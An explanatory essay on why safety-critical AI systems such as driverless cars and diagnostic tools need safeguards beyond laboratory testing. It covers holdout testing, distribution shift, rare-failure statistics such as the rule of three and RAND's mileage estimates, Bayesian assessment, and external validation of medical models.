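# Why AI systems that affect human lives need safeguards beyond laboratory testing

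## What a laboratory test shows, and what changes when lives depend on the system

AI systems now do work in which a mistake can hurt someone, such as driving taxis through city traffic or flagging suspected tumours on scans. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people. Developers first test such a system in the laboratory, which here means any evaluation before real use, whether on stored data, exam questions, simulated cases or a closed test site. Laboratory testing is enough for much software, but engineers and regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long wanted more. They add safeguards, which here means anything in a system or its use that keeps an error from injuring someone.

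### How a test on held-out data works

Most current AI rests on machine learning. Instead of writing rules, developers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples. To find out whether the result carries over to new cases, they set some examples aside before training, run the finished model on them and count the mistakes. Two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out the logic of this "holdout method". For each test case, an error score ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) lies from the correct answer y. The test result is the average over all n cases:

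$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the average score is the error rate, or the share of answers that are wrong. Accuracy is the share that are right. A model that misreads 100 of 10,000 test images has an error rate of 1% and an accuracy of 99%.

Developers want to know the expected error, which is the model's average error over all the cases it could meet, most of which nobody has collected. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the law of large numbers makes the test score a sound estimate of it. The test cases must be independent of the model, so developers cannot also train on them. They must be drawn independently from a single population, the same one new cases will come from. There must also be enough of them. If a model makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 images in a test that meets these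 conditions, its true error rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

An inexpensive laboratory test can reveal a lot, but it only estimates the model's average performance. It doesn't show which image the model will misread next or what will happen when it does.

### What the score takes for granted

Real use most obviously strains the condition about a single population. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it meets in use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study of practice up to the end of 2024, gives three causes. The training data may have gaps, such as too few examples of stop signs in snow. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the world. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital for veterans adopts an imaging system that its developers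 trained on a university hospital's patients. Because learning algorithms achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, the error rate rises when those cases become common.

An average also counts all errors equally unless someone chooses to weight them differently. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, observed in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) that the usual error scores measure an abstract distance between prediction and truth, with no reference to loss of life. Averages also mislead when a system handles few cases. Varshney argued that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its worst error matters more than its average error, because those patients may be far from a representative sample.

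The least obvious assumption in a laboratory test is that nobody reacts to the output. A model that predicts survival, for example, may change which patients get treated, and so change who survives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then reserves treatment for the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped most. Those patients now die sooner, as forecast, and the model separates long survivors from short ones even better than before,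 so a check of its accuracy alone would not reveal the harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past practice of treating everyone or no one. The proof doesn't show how often it happens in hospitals. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed outcomes both before and after it starts to guide treatment, the model has been useless for guiding treatment, because it has changed no outcomes.

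### The same 1% in two systems

Suppose a photo sorter that files pictures by subject and a detector that finds pedestrians for a driverless car each have a 1% error rate in the laboratory. (The other figures in this example are invented.) If a million people each add 100 photos a day, the sorter makes 100 million decisions and a million mistakes daily. Some photos of cats get filed under dogs. A few owners notice and move them, and nobody gets hurt.

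The detector runs in 1,000 cars, and each car has to brake or steer for 100 pedestrians a day. Across the fleet, the detector misses 1,000 of those 100,000 pedestrians each day. Suppose that a later camera frame, a laser range sensor or a human safety driver catches 999 of every 1,000 misses, leaving one a day. If one in ten of the remaining misses ends in a death, the fleet kills more than 30 people a year, even though its detector makes a thousandth as many mistakes as the photo sorter.

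The calculation has four factors:

expected harm = times the system acts × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

The laboratory test supplied only the error rate. Halving that rate would halve the deaths. If safeguards caught 99,999 of every 100,000 misses instead of 999 of every 1,000, deaths would fall a hundredfold, to about one every three years, with the same detector, which is the basic case for safeguards. However, the factors can depend on each other. A detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at night in one camera frame will probably miss them in the next one too, so a second look helps less than the multiplication suggests.

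The last factor is how severe the result is and whether anyone can undo it. An owner can move a misfiled photo back in seconds. A nurse may spot a wrong dose before it does lasting damage, but no one can undo a high-speed collision.

### When a laboratory test is enough

Varshney divided uses of machine learning into two types. Type A uses support consequential decisions, such as a medical diagnosis or a prison sentence. Developers are often unsure whether the data represent the people affected, and the system may make only a few predictions. Type B uses involve low-stakes decisions made at large scale, such as how much to compress a video stream or which news story to put at the top of a web page. Developers have billions of examples, and an average over millions of clicks fairly summarises what users will get. Varshney held that minimising average error is enough for Type B uses.

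By this reasoning, a laboratory test is enough if the test cases are plentiful and come from the same population as the cases in use, if errors do little harm and are reversible, and if people's reactions to the output do not change the outcomes the model predicts. Even the operators of Varshney's news page go slightly beyond the laboratory by comparing versions on live visitors. They can experiment this way because a badly chosen headline injures no one.

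Whether a model is safety-critical depends on how it is used. An image classifier that is harmless in a photo album becomes safety-critical when a carmaker uses it in a driving system. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, likewise allows organisations to give a system lower priority if they find it low-risk "in a specific context". NIST also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

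### How engineers assess a safety-critical system

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are states of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car heading at speed towards a person it has not detected. They express performance as a failure rate, the number of dangerous failures per mile, hour, patient or other unit of exposure. The National Academies cite commercial jets as the model of what this discipline can achieve. At the 2022 fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

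No system is perfectly safe, so the goal is to bring risk, the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, below a level that society tolerates. That level varies, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that people accept far more deaths on the roads than in the air. Engineers also specify the conditions in which a system may work. For vehicles, they call these conditions the operational design domain, which might be freeways in daylight and good weather.

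The procedure for all this is a functional safety assessment. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems across many industries; carmakers and railways have versions of their own. The International Electrotechnical Commission, or IEC, published the current edition in 2010 and closed voting on a new one on 13 November 2026. Assessors grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. By the National Academies' examples, traffic lights might need level 1 and the electronic flight controls of an airliner level 4, with more redundancy and stricter testing at each step up. The National Academies break the assessment into eight steps:

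1. Hazard analysis: engineers identify the hazards, what could cause them and what could follow.
2. Risk assessment: they estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, and so decide what to tackle first.
3. Mitigation development: they devise a way to reduce every risk they have found.
4. Safety requirements specification: they write down what the system and its safety measures must achieve, and how to test each measure.
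5. Design and development: they build the system to those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: they check that the system meets its specification, and also that a system meeting this specification is safe for its purpose.
7. Maintenance and monitoring: operators watch for anomalies and declining performance, and make repairs and updates.
8. Certification and documentation: the developer records the evidence and every later change, and obtains a certificate where the sector or the law demands one.

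Laboratory testing belongs to the sixth step. Its results mean little without the earlier steps, which determine what to test for and how well the system must perform.

### Why machine learning strains the procedure

The best image classifier the National Academies cite, from 2019, gets 97.0% of answers right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion, which is 30 million times lower than the classifier's. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet errors are counted per picture and safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour. The National Academies committee concluded that better learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and that engineers must design systems that stay safe when their learned parts make mistakes.

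Imperfect perception is the most direct source of trouble. Fog, darkness and distance make a camera image ambiguous whatever software processes it. The software also adds its own errors. It may have learned from data with gaps or wrong labels, or it may have learned an accidental pattern. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Traditional functional safety looks mainly for faults, meaning broken parts or code that does not match its specification. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred may have no fault. For road vehicles, a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, where a system works as intended but cannot handle the situation.

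Specifying what an AI system must do is harder still. An engineer can write down what a brake controller must do and check the code against the text, but nobody can describe in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. In practice the training examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies stress that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser reading. Safety then depends on the model behaving sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover. Mathematical proof helps only a little, because existing methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, with all the assumptions described above.

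A robot in a fenced factory cell works in a closed world that engineers can map completely, but a street is an open world, where new kinds of vehicle and obstacle appear even within the system's operating limits. A safe system would have to recognise that something is new and respond with caution, for instance by slowing down while the object is still 100 metres away. But neural networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so they can mistake a new object for a familiar one if it differs in some other respect. Software that checks whether the car is still within its operating limits may also rely on machine learning, in which case it makes errors too. Developers can test these detectors only on novelties they have already thought of, and the committee found that nobody can check before the system is in use whether those resemble the ones it will encounter.

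General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have an even wider range of uses, because people can ask them about almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this variety makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a model can fail, and that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

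### The main safeguards

The surest protection is to remove the hazard altogether, as airship builders did when they gave up hydrogen. Varshney lists this first among four general strategies from engineering. The others are to build in a margin, to make the system fail safely, as an electrical fuse does, and to surround it with procedures such as training and audits. Time narrows the choice. A diagnostic model can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor, but Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a system working in milliseconds can only stop or do something similarly simple. The safeguards in use for AI mostly fall under these headings:

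- Operating limits confine the system to conditions for which its developers have evidence.
- A runtime monitor checks the system while it works and can overrule it, switching to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as pulling over.
- Human supervision gives a person the task of noticing errors and the power to correct them.
- Staged introduction begins with few users, places or powers and adds more as evidence comes in.
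- Monitoring in service tracks performance after introduction, when patients, roads or equipment may change.
- Incident reporting and recall let operators and regulators learn from failures and withdraw or repair every copy of a faulty system.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

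## How much testing it takes to show that a rare failure is rare

Engineers want safety-critical systems to fail so rarely that a good one will usually complete its tests without a failure, but a mediocre one often will too. Statisticians therefore take a test record with no failures and calculate how high the system's failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. No number of passes proves that p is zero, but a high p makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

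$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that finds the tumour in all of 300 test scans could therefore still have a true miss rate of 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes 3,000 scans without a miss, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many scans. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%, a level carmakers sometimes accept for components. With one failure in n trials, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

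The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. People often misread it as the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what they knew about the system before the test.

### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have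 to drive about 435 million miles in total.

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes, and for two stronger claims. The distances below are in miles, at 95% confidence.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
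| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is so demanding because chance can easily hide a 20% difference. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths, and cars that were truly 20% safer would have about 43. But the count for the cars varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √43, or about 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is 1.645 standard deviations, exactly the margin that 95% confidence requires. Since the count will come out above its average about half the time, a fleet that really is 20% safer would still fail this test half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the distance n has to satisfy

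$$n = \lambda_{car}\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_{human} - \lambda_{car}}\right)^2$$

where each λ is a death rate per mile. The answer is 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars improved.

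The fleet of 100 cars is easier for critics to challenge. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and commercial fleets have since covered distances that no test fleet of 2016 could have. But a larger fleet doesn't change Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which concerned proof before release, because 100,000 cars on public roads are already in service and the public carries the risk while the evidence comes in.

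### The limit for software

Aviation has a stricter target. Under American guidance, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of its type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which implies a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand units.

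The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a system meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

Software might seem exempt from all this, because it does not wear out and a program is either correct or not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained in 1993 why it isn't. The two NASA researchers observed that the outside world feeds a program an unpredictable stream of inputs, so a fixed bug produces failures at random times. If the chance of failure per input is p and the program handles K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

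$$P(t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

A system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testing until that failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Developers repair the bugs they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether one could predict a program's later reliability by extrapolating the improvement from each repair. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running time. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000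 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that bugs causing frequent failures are found early, so the remaining bugs cause failures only rarely and fixing each one improves reliability less. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

They also calculated what a clean record should lead an observer to expect, if the observer starts with no opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

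$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby give a billion test hours, or 115,000 years, for the aviation target because they use even odds of a further billion hours without a failure, rather than the 95% confidence used in the rule of three.

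Systems that act rarely are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test time of 16 days for the same aviation target. An emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight controller is. However, someone has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

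### The same system in the same conditions

All these calculations assume that the system in use is the same one that was tested, but AI developers update their systems frequently. A repair may remove one fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. They could see no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, went further in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, arguing that after a change to one line of a car's planning software, the mileage count has to return to zero. That is too strict as a general rule, since engineers usually know something about what a change affects, but the miles driven before the change are certainly weaker evidence.

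The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a taxi fleet drives 1% of its miles on wet roads at night, and that its cars would kill someone once in every million of those miles. That alone would add up to one death per 100 million miles overall, close to the rate for human drivers in all conditions. If the company tested only in dry weather, it could drive 275 million miles without a death and learn nothing about the problem.

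Bloomfield and Rushby call for test cases drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations in real use, each in its true proportion. Haphazard use of the system does not produce such a sample. Developers must also judge every result correctly. These conditions are hard to meet even when the target is one failure in 1,000. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) devised a way to plan how much testing to do each quarter. They had to assume that the tests cover the system's operating limits evenly, but acknowledged that some parts of that range are harder to test than others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a company could easily accumulate miles on empty roads.

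### Counting what people knew before the test

The rule of three uses only the test results, which seems wasteful because engineers have usually analysed a system, simulated it and checked its parts before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability that the system is safe and revises it as results arrive. But a full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has grounds for so detailed an opinion. The assessor therefore has to invent some of the details, which can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

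*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the death rate is below our engineering goal". Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result. If testing has produced no deaths, the worst case puts the other 10% at a death rate just above the one the assessor wants to rule out, because death-free miles are weaker evidence against that rate than against any higher one.

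In their example, the goal ε is one hundredth of the human death rate, and the claim to be proved is that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate is p. If θ is the initial confidence that the cars meet the goal, their formula for n clean miles amounts to

$$\text{odds after the test} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means roughly doubling those odds, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

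The required mileage does fall, but almost entirely because of the starting belief. The 69 million miles raised confidence from 90% to 95%, and by the same formula someone who started at 95% would not need to drive at all. The result therefore depends on whether the initial 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation, or from checking simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier been sceptical that a developer's past successes could justify it. If a development method has worked in all of ten earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it fails on the next is still one in 12.

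The method also doesn't always reduce the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, after one death, it would take 3.9 billion miles to support a claim that would take 243 million under the classical calculation.

They also used it to calculate how much testing an updated car needs. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If engineers are certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did, because engineers started with 90% confidence that the first version met the engineering goal but have only the weaker belief that the second is at least as good as the first. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

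### Less serious events as a substitute

Crashes are much more common than deaths. Morton and colleagues give about 530,000 miles between crashes reported to the police in the United States, compared with 100 million between fatal ones. Testing a fleet can therefore provide some evidence about crashes within months. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 and had 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an analysis of those miles, which suggested that the fleet had fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers do but did not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

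Estimating a self-driving car's death rate from its crash rate assumes that the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same as for human drivers, which may not be true. A car that never scrapes a bumper while parking could still, very rarely, fail to detect a lorry across its path. The human figures are also uncertain, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock's adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human rate from 190 to 382 crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet that logs every bump will look worse than it should compared with the official figures.

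Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over, are even more frequent, but they are a worse measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that near-accidents predict accidents in the difficult, rare cases. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds that a company judged on disengagements has an incentive to reduce them instead of making the car safer. As the software improves, safety drivers may also trust it more and become slower to intervene when needed. Such counts can help a company plan its testing, but they are weak evidence about deaths.

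### Simulated miles and formal proof

Simulation can supply enough miles, but simulated traffic may not behave like real traffic. By 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulators. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagined a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program. Engineers then change the program, and once in 100 million times the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss the crash. They concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving itself. Simulated miles can still expose faults and support a starting belief for the Bayesian method, but a simulated mile should not count as much as a road mile.

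"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes replacing most of the test mileage with mathematical proof. It sets a target of no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and estimates that showing this statistically would take 30 billion miles. The rule of three, which gives 95% confidence, would require three times as many. The paper instead writes rules of careful driving as formulas, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For example, a car must keep enough distance to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. The paper aims to prove that a car following these rules never causes an accident, provided it perceives its surroundings correctly.

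Perception must still be tested on data, but by their account this takes only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The number is this low because the car has redundant sensing systems. If two systems each miss something dangerous about once in 32,000 hours, and they fail independently, they will fail together about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, roughly 95,000 hours without a miss would be enough to check each system's failure rate.

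The weak point of relying on two systems is the assumption that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would probably still not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini expected systems to fail together more often than independence would predict, because an input that is difficult for one is often difficult for another.

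Even with better proof software, a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the car and the road, and that description may be wrong. A guarantee that the car will not cause an accident also does not ensure a low death rate, since passengers can still die in crashes that are someone else's fault. Formal rules do help with planning, where they rule out whole classes of bad decisions that testing would have to find one at a time.

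### Why Bloomfield and Rushby reject testing alone for AI

Regulators certify aircraft even though nobody has tested their software for a billion hours, and the safety record suggests that the process works. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers study the design until they understand how each critical part works and why it should contain no serious fault. If the engineers can justify 95% confidence that there is no such fault, then n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n likely, whereas without prior knowledge they would give only even odds of another n.

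The maker also doesn't need evidence for the fleet's whole lifetime on the first day. If a few aircraft will fly a total of 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to release them. The first year's experience then supports a second year with more aircraft, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised it because the earliest passengers face the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but argue that the practice is ethical if the initial confidence is well founded and the first year's risk is already tolerable. Koopman accepts the method on that condition, but rejects it when the only evidence is testing and accumulated experience.

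Machine learning systems don't meet this condition, because a trained network is too opaque for the kind of understanding that aviation engineers rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such understanding is currently infeasible for AI, and they call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative. Without that understanding, there is no basis for the 95%, so the tenfold gain and the case for bootstrapping are both lost.

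They therefore recommend trusting the AI parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components that engineers can verify. This is difficult when the simpler component would itself need AI to see the road, and they accept that the AI also needs to be made more reliable. In such a design, testing still has to show how often the AI fails, but the AI can be allowed to fail more often than the whole system. Three thousand representative trials without a failure can support a claim that the AI fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the whole system may fail only once in a billion uses, the components around the AI then have to stop all but one in a million of its failures.

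## Tests on stored data and in simulation, and what happens in a new place

Developers rarely have thousands of trials from the place where a system will be used, so they test on stored records or in a simulator. AI systems now score very well on such tests, but some of these systems do much worse in a new hospital or on a real road.

### Diagnosis in the laboratory

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version. MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks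 the panel's work for consistency.

The test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published for teaching. The system receives two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only the findings the system requests. If the published case lacks a result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the request wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers found eight doubtful ones, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

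This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is, and AI already scores near 100% on such exams. Dominic King of Microsoft AI told Reuters that no patient had ever come to see him with "a nice summary" (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. Physicians without those materials were right in 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Other systems have also beaten doctors on such tests. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly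 right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians.

The comparison still favors the machine in one respect, because the physicians worked alone, whereas in practice a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The 2025 experiment recruited only generalists and barred them from using search engines, so its result for physicians was even lower, at 20%.

The larger gaps concern the patients. Nobody in the journal's cases was healthy or had a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient didn't have. The emergency cases are closer to daily practice, but they too come from stored records. A simulated patient doesn't wait six hours for a scan or forget to mention a drug. Simulated patients also aren't treated, so we can't tell from the scores whether better diagnoses would improve health. Microsoft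 plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston use the system while physicians assess them independently.

### What a rare disease does to an accurate alarm

Leaving out healthy patients matters because they produce most of the false alarms. Two numbers describe an alarm's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves alone. Staff on a ward need to know something else, which is the share of alerts that are correct. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, and it also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill:

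$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{\text{sens} \times \text{prev}}{\text{sens} \times \text{prev} + (1-\text{spec}) \times (1-\text{prev})}$$

An alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Developers often test on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. With 500 of each, the alarm flags 450 ill patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its alerts are correct. On a ward where 2% of patients are ill, 1,000 patients include 20 ill ones. The alarm flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so only 18 of its 116 alerts, about 16%, are correct.

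| Share of patients who are ill | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The alarm is the same in every row. Developers would have to raise its specificity to 99.8% to make 90% of its alerts correct on the 2% ward. Overall accuracy hides this problem, since an alarm that never sounded would be 98% accurate on that ward, while the real one is 90% accurate.

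*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate diagnostic AI, gives a milder example. A heart test with 80% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity, used on 1,000 people of whom 200 are ill, produces 160 correct alerts and 100 false ones. The review adds that sensitivity itself can fall if the new patients have milder or earlier disease than those in the test set. In that case, the table above is too optimistic.

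Hazards can be much rarer in real patient messages than in scripted test cases. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 text messages that American patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had sent to their care teams. Three physicians independently judged whether each message described a hazard, such as an overdose or a heart problem. They found hazards in 8.2% of the messages, compared with 65.9% in a set of 41 cases scripted by physicians.

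GPT-5.5 found 32% of the hazards in the real messages, Claude Opus 4.7 found 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2%, although all three had instructions to err on the side of caution. GPT-5.5 flagged 305 messages, of which 53 (17%) contained hazards. If hazards had been as common in the real messages as in the scripted set, 82% of its alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

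The physicians mostly agreed with each other before they discussed any case, so the messages weren't simply unreadable. But the models had to decide from a single message, without the follow-up questions that MAI-DxO is built to ask. Simpler classifiers trained on messages from the same clinics also performed poorly. The best-balanced one caught 59% of hazards and correctly passed 59% of harmless messages. Two arrangements caught more than 80% of hazards, but they sent 729 and 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician.

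### When a model moves to another hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place that wasn't used to build it. Zech and colleagues made the case for it in 2018 in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

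The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. A network could identify which of the two original institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the other original institution, so ranking the images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

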